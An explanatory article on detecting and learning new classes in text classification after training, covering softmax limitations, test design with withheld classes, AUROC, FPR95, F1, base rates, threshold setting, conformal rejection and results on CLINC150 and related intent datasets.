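# Detecting and learning new classes in text classification after training

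## Why a classifier mislabels texts from classes it has never seen

Text classification assigns each incoming text to one class from a list. A classifier might assign a news article to a topic, a spoken request to a function of a voice assistant, or an unsigned review to its author. Most classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which people label thousands of texts with their classes and a training procedure adjusts a model until its output agrees with the labels. The list of classes stays fixed after training, but the incoming texts change, and eventually some belong to no class on the list.

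*A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) uses the COVID-19 pandemic as its example. Journalists began to write about the pandemic only after the outbreak of December 2019, so no earlier classifier had a class for it. According to *Topic Modeling and Progression of American Digital News Media* (2021), the number of pandemic articles grew rapidly up to the beginning of April 2020, and domestic health accounted for more than 40% of all the articles sampled from the New York Post, CNN, the Washington Post and ABC.

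Suppose a news site trained its classifier in mid-2019 on four topics: politics, sport, economy and technology. These are the known classes, the ones with labelled examples in the training data, and K is their number, here 4. COVID-19 is a novel class, one that appears only after training and has no training examples. N is the number of novel classes. When the first article about closed schools and shops comes in, the classifier might label it politics. It has to choose one of the four known classes because of how its last layer computes the output.

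### From text to probabilities

A neural classifier first turns a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the text. *DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) does this with a convolutional network that turns each word into a vector, slides 450 filters over runs of three to five words, and keeps each filter's strongest response. More recent systems mostly start from BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, and train it further on the labelled examples. In both cases, training on the labelled examples shapes the embedding to tell the known classes apart and does nothing to reserve a separate region for texts from other classes.

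From the embedding the network computes K logits, one raw score per known class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here are some invented logits for the article about closed schools.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 2.0 | 7.39 | 53% |
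| Economy | 1.5 | 4.48 | 32% |
| Technology | 0.5 | 1.65 | 12% |
| Sport | −1.0 | 0.37 | 3% |

The probabilities sum to one because the formula divides each term by the total. Subtracting 5 from every logit, so that they run from −3 down to −6, leaves the probabilities unchanged because the factor exp(−5) cancels. An article that fits none of the four topics, and so has low logits for all of them, can therefore get the same 53% for politics as one that fits politics fairly well and economy almost as well. The 53% is the probability of politics *given that* the article belongs to one of the four topics. Shu and colleagues attribute softmax's inability to reject a text to this normalisation over the training classes.

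Training does not correct this. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Every training text belongs to one of the four classes, so no example trains the network to give all four low scores.

The top probability also cannot fall below 1/K, which is 25% in this case. A low top probability is some evidence that a text is novel, and the standard baseline flags texts that score below a threshold, but many novel texts do not score low. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a model built for a closed set of classes can assign examples of unknown classes to a known class with high confidence.

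A classifier that picks the class with the highest logit divides the whole embedding space, including the parts far from any training text, into K regions, one for each known class. The risk of assigning a known class in those distant parts is called open-space risk. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that an example from a new class can never get the right label if it falls in a known class's region.

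In *MOSLD-Bench*, Costache, Dragomir and colleagues (2026) tested how unseen classes affect BERT models. They trained the models on four classes in each of twelve languages, froze them, and tested them on three sets with increasing numbers of classes. The English texts come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and the three English test sets cover 7, 10 and 14 classes.

| English test set | Accuracy, known classes | Accuracy, novel classes | Overall accuracy |
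|---|---|---|---|
| 7 classes | 99.8% | 0% | 57.0% |
| 10 classes | 99.8% | 0% | 39.9% |
| 14 classes | 99.9% | 0% | 28.5% |

The frozen model scores zero on novel classes because it has no output for them. Its overall accuracy, shown in the last column, follows the share of texts that still belong to known classes, which is four sevenths (57.1%), four tenths (40%) and four fourteenths (28.6%). In Chinese, where novel classes supply most of the third set, overall accuracy drops to 9.9% while accuracy on the known classes is still 98.9%. A team that monitors its classifier with the original labelled test data would therefore miss the drop.

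### The closed-world assumption and the two-stage pipeline

Text classification ordinarily relies on the closed-world assumption that every class in the test data also occurred in the training data. When this assumption fails, the system has to recognise that a text belongs to no known class (novelty detection) and then learn the new classes so that it labels later examples correctly (accommodation).

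*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Novelty Detection and Accommodation in NLP* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) combines detecting new classes and learning them into one sequence, in which most of the practical difficulties appear. The task is to identify who wrote an Amazon review. The initial training data cover K = 100 authors with 500 reviews each.

At the detection stage, the system receives 20,000 new reviews, half by the K = 100 known authors and half by N = 100 novel ones. For each review, it can answer with one of the known authors or "novel", which gives K+1 = 101 possible answers.

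In the feedback phase that follows, the system receives the author's name for each novel review it correctly reported as novel. These labeled reviews form the feedback set, which excludes reviews that the system wrongly attributed to a known author.

At the accommodation stage, the system has to identify the author of each review in another batch, this time from K+N = 200 possible authors. It can use the original training data and the feedback set.

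Mistakes in the first stage affect the second. Suppose there are 10,000 novel reviews, and a system reports 8,000 reviews as novel, of which 6,000 really are. The feedback set then holds those 6,000, and the system learns nothing from the 4,000 novel reviews it missed. If those 4,000 include all 100 reviews by one novel author, the system has no examples of that author but will still have to recognise the author later. A system that reported every review as novel would collect all 10,000 labels but get every known author wrong at the detection stage, which is why Varshney and colleagues score both stages.

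*Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) uses terms from biometrics for the three kinds of error possible at detection. In a false acceptance, the system gives a novel text a known label, as when it labels the COVID-19 article as politics. In a false rejection, it reports a text from a known class as novel. Misidentification is the ordinary mistake of confusing two known classes.

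The feedback phase provides labels that may not be available in real use, because someone has to read and label the rejected texts, including the false alarms, and nobody may have the time. Category discovery instead uses an algorithm to group the rejected texts without labels. However, a group can be coherent and still be useless as a class. In their survey, Costache and colleagues give the example of a classifier with the classes sports, politics and economics. "Culture" would fit beside them, but "breaking news" would not, because breaking news can be about any of the three.

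### Four kinds of class and many names for the task

Research on this problem grew up in several communities at once, and the vocabulary shows it. The most useful way to sort the names is to ask what a system has in hand before the first novel text arrives. Geng and colleagues do so with four kinds of class. The names go back to Donald Rumsfeld's remark that "there are known knowns", and Geng and colleagues themselves added the unknown known classes to an earlier scheme:

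- Known known classes have labelled training examples. Politics and sport are of this kind.
- Known unknown classes are present in training only as negative examples, such as a heap of recipes and crossword clues marked "none of our topics". They need not form meaningful classes.
- Unknown known classes have no training examples, but some description of them exists. An editor who plans a climate section and has not yet published an article for it has one.
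- Unknown unknown classes have neither examples nor a description. In mid-2019 COVID-19 was one.

Papers don't all use these terms the same way. For instance, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses "unknown known" for test examples from the known classes, which is completely different from how Geng and colleagues define it. The common task names correspond to the definitions of Geng and colleagues as follows.

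| Name of the task | In hand at training | Answer for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with a reject option | Examples of K classes, and an assurance that no others will come | One of K, or no answer when unsure |
| Learning with a background class | Examples of K classes and of known unknowns | One of K, or "background" |
| Zero-shot classification | Names or descriptions of the new classes | One of the named classes |
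| Novelty detection, strict sense | Examples of the known classes | Known or novel |
| Open-set recognition, open-world classification | Examples of K classes | One of K, or "none of them" |
| Out-of-scope or open intent detection | Examples of K user requests | One of K, or "unsupported" |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually examples of K classes | One of K, or "out of distribution" |
| Open-set learning and discovery | Examples of K classes, later unlabelled texts | One of K, or a class found on the way |

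The reject option in the first row does not solve the COVID-19 problem. Geng and colleagues stress that a classifier with this option still assumes that one of its classes is correct. It abstains when it might confuse two of them, such as politics and economy.

Zero-shot classification comes closer to handling new classes. The survey by Costache and colleagues describes one method, which uses a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model checks whether the article implies "this text is about politics", then does the same for each other topic on a list. A user can add COVID-19 by typing one more line. But until someone knows about the new topic and adds it, the list is as fixed as the set of classes in a trained classifier.

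The tasks in the middle rows of the table overlap heavily. Yang and colleagues separate them by four questions: whether the classes change or only the appearance of the input, whether there is one known class or several, whether the system must also tell the known classes apart, and whether it receives all the data at once or trains first and gets the test data later. In this scheme, novelty detection is a yes-or-no decision, and open-set recognition also requires correct labels for the known classes. Other work uses the terms more loosely. *Text Classification with Novelty Detection* (Qin, Hu and Liu, 2020), despite its title, addresses the K+1 problem and calls it open-world classification in the text.

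Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection used to differ mainly in how people built the tests. Open-set tests held out some classes of one dataset, while out-of-distribution tests brought in a second dataset. In work on images, this distinction has effectively disappeared, according to Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. The two approaches still differ in the unknown classes they expect. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) observes that open-set methods implicitly assume unknown classes fairly close to the known ones, while out-of-distribution detection covers any kind of semantic departure. *Category Discovery* (2025) notes that neither approach groups the examples it flags.

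### A new class or a new style

A text can be unfamiliar without belonging to a new class. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, whose distribution is the same for every class. A semantic shift introduces a class that was absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the setting but keeps the same classes, as in a move from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads. Reviewers on both sites use much the same words of praise ("best", "beautifully"), but those on GoodReads write "book" instead of "movie".

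A new domain calls for a different response than a new class. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews. It got 93.8% accuracy on reviews from the same collection and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses, which it had not trained on. A detector that rejected the Yelp reviews as unfamiliar would have discarded thousands of correct answers. Other classifiers were less accurate on new data. One trained on Yelp fell from 98.2% to 88.9% on short film reviews, and a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another lost 22.6 points between two datasets. Even in these cases the classes had not changed much, so the remedy is to adapt the model to the new domain rather than add a class.

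The labels determine which features count as background, as is clear in the three applications that most research on text uses.

User intents are the requests that a voice assistant or chatbot can handle. CLINC150, a standard test collection, has 150 intents in ten domains, along with queries that match none of them. Slang and odd phrasing are background features here, meaning that they don't determine the intent. Erlygin and Zaytsev cite them as one reason an ordinary request can land far from its class. The queries are short, and those for similar intents may differ by a single word.

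COVID-19 is an example of a new class in news classification, where subject matter defines the classes and the writer's style is incidental. Topics overlap, especially politics and the economy, and a single article can belong to two.

In authorship classification, by contrast, writing style defines the classes and subject matter is background. A classifier may mistake a known author for a new one when someone who has only reviewed kitchen knives reviews a novel, and it may mistake an impostor for the author they imitate. New authors also appear constantly, so a list of classes soon becomes incomplete.

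### Near and far novelty

Novel classes also differ in how far they are from the known ones. Near novelty resembles the known classes in subject and wording, while far novelty comes from a different domain. For the flight-booking system, the meal voucher example is near and a request to play music is far. This distance depends on which classes the classifier knows. COVID-19 articles would be close to a health news class. The four-topic classifier above has no such class, although its politics and economy sections share many words with those articles.

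Far novelty, where new classes differ greatly from the known ones, is easier to detect, so tests that rely on it can make a detector look better than it is. Miyai and colleagues report that the common image benchmark pairs one large collection with unrelated ones, which may make them easy to separate, and that recent work therefore divides the classes of a single collection into known and unknown. Qin and colleagues did the same for text with two news collections, using three, five or seven of ten topics for training and all ten for testing. A test that splits one collection can still be easy, since DBpedia's companies and plants have less in common than two sections of a newspaper.

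The most extreme tests use texts written for a different task entirely, such as sentence pairs from a logic exercise given to a classifier of film reviews. Arora and colleagues exclude such texts from their study, arguing that users typically know what a system is for and seldom send it unrelated texts.

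## Building a test and choosing the rejection threshold

Testing how well a detector recognises new classes requires texts that certainly belong to none of the known ones. Testers usually get them by taking a fully labelled dataset and treating some of its classes as unknown.

### Withholding classes from training

Shu and colleagues ran such a test on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 online discussion groups with about 1,000 messages each. The procedure, which they took over from earlier work, goes like this:

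1. Split the texts of every class into 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing.
2. Pick the known classes at random. At 25% known, these are 5 of the 20 groups.
3. Remove the other 15 groups from the training and validation texts.
4. Train the classifier on the 5 known groups.
5. Test it on messages from all 20 groups. A message from a withheld group counts as correct only if the system rejects it.
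6. Repeat with ten random choices of known groups and average the results. Then do the same with 50% and 75% of the groups known.

Researchers still use much the same design. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) keeps 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes in three datasets of user requests and repeats each setting with ten random seeds.

Repeating the draw matters because some choices of groups to withhold make the test much easier than others. For example, 20 Newsgroups has one group about IBM PC hardware and another about Mac hardware, and withholding only one of them makes a harder test than keeping both. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 groups from 20, so the result of a single draw is weak evidence, and a tester should report the spread over the draws along with the average.

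Whoever builds the test chooses what share of the classes is known, and this choice changes the results a good deal. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) defines "openness" as the number of labels unseen in training divided by the number of all labels, so a test with 25% of its classes known has an openness of 0.75. If the classes are equally common, three quarters of the test texts are from unseen classes, which is far more than most systems in use are likely to receive.

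Choosing the withheld classes at random also mixes unknown classes that resemble the known ones with unknown classes that don't. Some image tests separate the two. In one test in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown ones are vehicles, devices and food. In another, the unknown classes resemble the known ones. A tester of a voice assistant could do the same by withholding every type of banking request in one run and only individual types in another.

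If the test also covers accommodation, each withheld class needs enough texts for two batches. The classifier has to detect the first batch as new and later label the second by class name. Varshney and colleagues use two batches in this way in their review-author task.

Even a careful split leaves some texts with a questionable label. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) trained a detector on business stories from the AG News collection and treated its science and technology stories as novel. They read the novel stories that the detector scored as most familiar. Most were about earnings and markets, such as a report of higher profits at Intel. A reader might well file that story under business, so a detector's misses are worth reading before counting them all as errors.

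### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Most detectors compute a novelty score for each text and report the text as novel if the score is above a rejection threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more novel texts but also wrongly reports more known ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. The curve plots the share of novel texts caught against the share of known texts wrongly reported, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel text scores higher than a randomly chosen known one.

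Suppose four known texts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three novel texts score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The novel text at 0.3 scores higher than two of the known texts, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than all four. The novel text therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 possible pairs of one novel and one known text, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

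AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it requires no threshold, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether anyone can find a good one. It also ignores confusion among the known classes, and it averages over thresholds no one would use, such as those that reject half of all known texts.

The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, usually written FPR95, describes one point on the curve. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. Here novel texts are positive, so the tester lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of them and then measures what share of the known texts it wrongly flags. Some researchers instead count known texts as positive. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the known texts, and FPR95 is then the share of novel texts accepted as known. Erlygin and Zaytsev follow this second convention with their "false positive identification rate",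 the share of unknown texts that the system accepts.

The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector. A detector that wrongly rejects 5% of known texts and catches 60% of novel ones has an FPR95 of 40% when known is the positive class. When novel is the positive class, its FPR95 is the share of known texts it would reject at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of novel texts, which can't be calculated from these two figures.

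Both measures show how much easier a test becomes when the novel texts come from another dataset. Shaheen and Mendelson tested a score that compares a text's probability under a language model before and after the model is fine-tuned on known texts. These are the results for the smaller of their two models, with novel texts as the positive class.

| Known texts | Novel texts | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
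| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI sentence pairs | 0.999 | 0.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 0.998 | 0.7% |
| Five intents from SNIPS | Two other SNIPS intents | 0.975 | 15% |
| 150 intents from CLINC150 | Its out-of-scope queries | 0.866 | 56% |
| One topic from AG News | The other three topics | 0.73–0.82 | 67–80% |

A detector can tell a newsgroup message from a film review by layout, length or vocabulary. In the lower rows, the known and novel texts differ mainly in meaning. On CLINC150, even with an AUROC of 0.866, the detector would have to reject 56% of the ordinary queries to catch 95% of the out-of-scope ones.

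### F1 and what it hides

F1 measures the system's actual answers at one threshold. For the novel class, precision is the share of reports that are right and recall is the share of novel texts that the system reports. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Testers usually report three scores. Novel F1 is the F1 score for all withheld classes, treated as a single class. Known F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the K known classes. Overall F1 is the average over all K+1 classes.

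Overall F1 mostly reflects the known classes, because the novel class counts as only one of K+1 classes however many texts it has. *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary* (2023) tests a method called CLAB on CLINC150 with 38 of 150 intents known, and reports a novel F1 of 94.5%, a known F1 of 80.9% and an overall F1 of 81.3%. The novel class makes up most of that test but has a weight of only 1/39 in the overall F1. Missed novel texts also lower the overall F1 by reducing the precision of the known classes they are assigned to.

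Novel F1 has the opposite weakness. It rises with the share of novel texts in the test, even for a system that has learned nothing and labels every text "novel". Such a system has 100% recall and precision equal to the share of novel texts. On the usual CLINC150 test with 25% of intents known, 80% of the queries are novel, so its novel F1 is 89%.

In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) compared their method with several earlier ones on this dataset. Here are some of their novel F1 scores beside those of the system that always answers "novel". The comparison is approximate because they divided the data slightly differently. DA-ADB is an earlier method that learns a boundary around each known class.

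| Intents known | Always "novel" | Softmax threshold | DA-ADB | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89% | 59% | 93% | 95% |
| 50% | 75% | 64% | 90% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 64% | 86% | 87% |

When a quarter or half of the intents are known, the standard softmax baseline does worse than rejecting everything. Xu and colleagues attribute the falling scores in their results to the growing overlap in meaning between known and novel queries as more intents become known. That may contribute, but much of the drop could come from the smaller share of novel queries, since the score for always answering "novel", which involves no model, falls by 31 points.

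The method of Xu and colleagues has the best novel F1 in every row. But with 75% of intents known, its known F1 is 66%, against 88% for DA-ADB, and its accuracy over all queries is 80%, against 87%. A voice assistant built on it would reject unsupported requests slightly better than one built on DA-ADB, but handle supported ones much worse. Xu and colleagues point out that their rejection step is separate from the classifier that follows it, so a better classifier could handle the supported requests. Until someone tests that combination, novel F1 and known F1 need to be reported together.

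*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticises accuracy, macro-F1 and ROC measures for failing to evaluate open-set classifiers as people would use them. The effect of the base rate, the share of texts that are novel, is a good example of this gap between evaluation and use.

### The same detector at two base rates

Take again the detector that wrongly rejects 5% of known texts and catches 60% of novel ones, and give it 10,000 texts.

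| | 5% novel | 50% novel |
|---|---|---|
| Novel texts | 500 | 5,000 |
| Known texts | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| Novel texts caught | 300 | 3,000 |
| Known texts wrongly reported | 475 | 250 |
| All reports | 775 | 3,250 |
| Share of reports that are right | 39% | 92% |
| Novel F1 | 47% | 73% |

The detector and its threshold are the same in both columns. Its AUROC is also the same, because AUROC depends on how novel texts rank against known ones, not on how many there are of each. But most reports in the left column are false alarms, while almost all reports in the right column are correct, although the detector misses 2,000 novel texts there instead of 200.

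If p is the share of novel texts, r the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of known texts it wrongly reports, the precision of the reports is:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Half of this detector's reports are right when 7.7% of the texts are novel, but only 11% are right when the share of novel texts falls to 1%. A tester who has measured r and f on a benchmark can combine them with the share of novel texts expected in real use to estimate what fraction of reports would be right. This only works if the novel texts in real use are about as hard to recognise as those in the benchmark.

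### Setting a threshold from known texts

Before launching a classifier, a team has texts only from the known classes. The simplest way to choose the threshold is to hold some of these texts out of training, compute their novelty scores and set the threshold so that an acceptable share of the scores falls above it. With 2,000 held-out texts and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold goes just below the 100th highest score.

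The validation texts must be ones the model did not train on. A network usually assigns higher probabilities to its training texts than to unseen texts from the same classes, so a threshold set on training texts would reject more texts from known classes than intended.

Rashwan and colleagues describe this approach and another, which tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02 and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy on known intents. The second criterion alone gives no reason to reject anything. Rejecting a known text never corrects its label, so accuracy on known texts can only stay level or fall as the system rejects more. Choosing the threshold therefore requires something else, such as a tolerated loss of accuracy or a set of stand-in novel texts.

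Shu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class. Their network gives each known class its own probability and rejects a text if every probability is below its class's threshold. For each class, they take the probabilities that the network assigns to the class's own training texts and estimate their standard deviation σ around 1. The threshold is 1 − 3σ, but never below 0.5. A class with σ = 0.1 gets a threshold of 0.7.

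On 20 Newsgroups with 25% of classes known, replacing a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every class with the fitted thresholds raised overall F1 from 75.9% to 82.3%. With 75% known, the same change lowered F1 from 87.4% to 86.2%. Stricter thresholds help when many texts are novel but do more harm than good when few are, so the best threshold depends on the share of novel texts.

### Review budgets and error costs

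Sometimes the threshold depends on how many texts people can read. If a team can review 500 out of 10,000 texts a day, it can sort them by novelty score and review the top 500, so the threshold changes with each day's texts. If 5% of the texts are novel, the detector in the example above reports 775, so the team would have to raise the threshold and accept more misses. On a day with a major new topic, novel texts would fill all 500 places and many more would have to wait for review. Varshney and colleagues score systems over a range of such limits instead of at one.

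Besides texts with high novelty scores, a person may need to review texts that are close to the threshold or lie between two known classes, because the system may misclassify those too. Erlygin and Zaytsev tested how well different scores find errors of every kind. They removed the most uncertain texts first and measured how quickly F1 on the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than removing texts at random and 1 means removing all the errors first. On CLINC150, with a threshold that accepts 10% of the out-of-scope queries, ranking by closeness to the threshold scored 0.15. Their own score, which adds an estimate of how ambiguous a text's wording is, reached 0.73. On questions from Yahoo Answers, ranking by closeness to the threshold scored −0.18, which is worse than choosing texts at random.

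When the team knows how much harm each type of error does, it can choose the threshold that minimises the total. Suppose a false alarm wastes 1 unit of someone's time and a missed novel text does 10 times as much harm. If the system could give the true probability that a text is novel, the team should report every text whose probability exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. Novelty scores are rarely true probabilities, so in practice the team compares thresholds by their error rates. Here are two settings of an imaginary detector, again with 10,000 texts.

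| Setting | Known texts wrongly reported | Novel texts caught | Cost at 5% novel | Cost at 50% novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict about reporting | 5% | 60% | 2,475 | 20,250 |
| Ready to report | 20% | 85% | 2,650 | 8,500 |

The strict setting costs slightly less when novel texts are rare, but the other setting costs less than half as much when they are common. To fill in the column for novel texts caught, the team needs novel texts or substitutes from classes it withheld from training.

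### Conformal rejection

The share of known texts rejected in validation is only an estimate of the share rejected later. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns it into a guarantee. The team sets aside n known texts for calibration, computes their novelty scores and gives each new text a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration texts with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system reports the text as novel if p is at most α, the tolerated rate of false alarms. With 999 calibration texts and α = 0.05, it reports a text if no more than 49 of them score at least as high. A new text that belongs to a known class and comes from the same source as the calibration texts is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50 and being falsely reported as novel. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty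 Quantification* (2021) presents the equivalent rule with a threshold on the score. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies the rule to detecting machine-written text, to limit the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration texts and new texts from known classes could swap places without changing their joint probability. A change of style or domain breaks this assumption. If a team calibrated a film-review classifier on IMDB and then used it on Yelp reviews, the classifier might label far more than 5% of them as novel.

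The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team could have drawn. According to *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025), the false-alarm rate for any one set follows a beta distribution. With 99 calibration texts and α = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, so a rate of 8% would not be unusual. With 999 texts, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. A team that wants to be 90% sure of staying at or below 5% can use a cut-off stricter than 0.05, about 0.041 for 999 texts.

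The guarantee also does not hold for each class separately. A detector could reject 5% of all texts from known classes but 40% of those from one unusual class. Calibrating each class separately would fix this but requires many more texts. With 20 validation texts in a class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so at α = 0.05 the system could reject only texts that score higher than all 20.

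Conformal rejection controls the false-alarm rate, but the number of novel texts it catches depends on the quality of the score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* stresses that the method needs a good score to find outliers. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) reports that its standard version, which gives each query a set of plausible intents, detected out-of-scope queries poorly compared with a variant designed for them. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the text is known. In the base-rate example, where few texts were novel, 61% of the texts flagged as novel were actually known, even though the false-alarm rate was 5%.

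### Tuning on the test's novel classes

If a tester uses texts from the withheld classes to choose the threshold, the result will look better than it should. Suppose most known texts score below 0.3 and texts from the withheld classes score around 0.6. The tester might set the threshold at 0.45, which works very well on the test. But if texts from a new class score around 0.4 after launch, the detector will miss most of them. Because the tester fitted the threshold to the withheld classes, the test result is not a fair estimate of how well the detector will find classes that nobody has seen. Using the withheld classes to choose between models or training settings causes the same problem.

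Some published methods use examples of unseen classes for tuning. Shu and colleagues criticise OpenMax, an earlier method from image recognition, for needing such examples to tune its settings. Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope samples to help set the width of the boundaries around their known classes, and the width for CLINC150 differed from that for their other two datasets. They argue that these samples did not influence the result because they are distributed differently from the out-of-scope texts in the test. Even so, their detector was tuned using information about novel texts, so an advantage of one or two points over a method tuned only on known texts is hard to interpret.

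A tester can safely tune the threshold on novel classes by withholding two separate groups of them from training, one for validation and one for the test. For authorship, Erlygin and Zaytsev use 200 authors for validation, half known and half unknown, and 200 different authors for the test. If the threshold fits the validation authors too closely, the test will show it. When the texts are dated, a team can instead tune on earlier texts and test on later ones. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), which studies rejection risk in a clinical language-model system, chooses thresholds on validation data and measures the results on 19 later weeks of use.

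### CLINC150 and the other intent datasets

Withheld classes also have a drawback, because each consists of many similar texts, whereas the requests that a voice assistant cannot handle are varied, one-off questions. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a dataset built to include such requests.

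The dataset has 23,700 short queries written by paid crowd workers. Of these, 22,500 belong to the 150 intents, with 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries for each. The other 1,200 are out of scope, for example "how are my sports teams doing". Some were failed attempts to write a query for one of the 150 intents, and workers wrote the others in response to prompts on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so people who knew the 150 intents well had to check them. Larson and colleagues used 100 out-of-scope queries for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for the test.

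They compared three ways of handling these queries:

- Train the classifier with out-of-scope queries as a 151st class.
- Train on the 150 intents and reject a query if the top probability is below a threshold.
- Train one classifier to separate in-scope from out-of-scope queries and a second to assign the intent.

BERT was the most accurate of their seven classifiers on known intents. Its results were as follows.

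| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| 151st class, 100 out-of-scope training queries | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| 151st class, 250 out-of-scope training queries | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold on the top probability | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two classifiers, in-scope training data cut to 1,000 queries | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two classifiers, 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added as out-of-scope | 96.0% | 40.4% |

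With the threshold, BERT gave a known label to 477 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries and made few mistakes on in-scope queries. Rasa, a commercial-style toolkit trained with 250 out-of-scope queries, had the highest out-of-scope recall of any system at 66.0%, but its in-scope accuracy was only 90.9%. Adding Wikipedia sentences did little for BERT, probably because they look nothing like requests to an assistant.

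Larson and colleagues chose recall as their measure because a wrong answer does more harm than asking the user to rephrase. They tuned the threshold on out-of-scope validation queries, so even the 52.3% recall relies on examples that a new system might not have. Out-of-scope queries made up about 3% of the validation data and 18% of the test data. If they tuned for overall accuracy, this would have favoured a threshold that rejected too few queries in the test.

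Two other datasets commonly appear beside CLINC150. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (2020) gives these sizes.

| Dataset | Classes | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 intents in ten domains | 15,000 | 3,000 | 5,700 |
| BANKING77 | 77 intents in banking | 9,003 | 1,000 | 3,080 |
| StackOverflow | 20 technical topics | 12,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

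BANKING77 tests near novelty, since every withheld intent is also about banking. Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even on the same dataset. The 5,700 test queries in the table match 4,500 in-scope queries plus all 1,200 out-of-scope ones, while Larson and colleagues tested on 1,000 of the out-of-scope queries. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) notes that two earlier papers on grouping queries dropped the out-of-scope queries. Rashwan and colleagues add all 1,200 to every test, including those on BANKING77 and StackOverflow. A question about sports teams, for example, is much easier to reject than a withheld banking request.

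### Scores on CLINC150 in 2025 and 2026

On the test with withheld intents, the best F1 scores on novel intents are high and have changed little. With 25% of intents known, CLAB reached 94.5% in 2023, and Xu and colleagues' method reached 95.0% in 2026. Rashwan and colleagues report F1 gains of 8–20% on out-of-scope intents over recent baselines across their datasets, with the largest gains where training data were scarce.

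The original out-of-scope queries remain harder. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model. Rodrigues and Vas fine-tuned RoBERTa with out-of-scope queries as an extra class, and gave Haiku only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope". The precision figures below are calculated from their recall and F1.

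| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 98% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training examples | 89.2% | 85.6% | 84% | 85.0% |

RoBERTa's results are almost the same as BERT's in 2019 with 250 out-of-scope training queries, so a newer encoder of similar size did not close the gap. The language model caught far more of the out-of-scope queries, but its in-scope accuracy was 6.8 points lower than RoBERTa's, though Rodrigues and Vas call it comparable. The two differences nearly cancel on this test, where RoBERTa got 89.1% of all 5,500 queries right and the language model got 88.5%. Rodrigues and Vas tested only one language model and one encoder, and they expect larger models to change the numbers.

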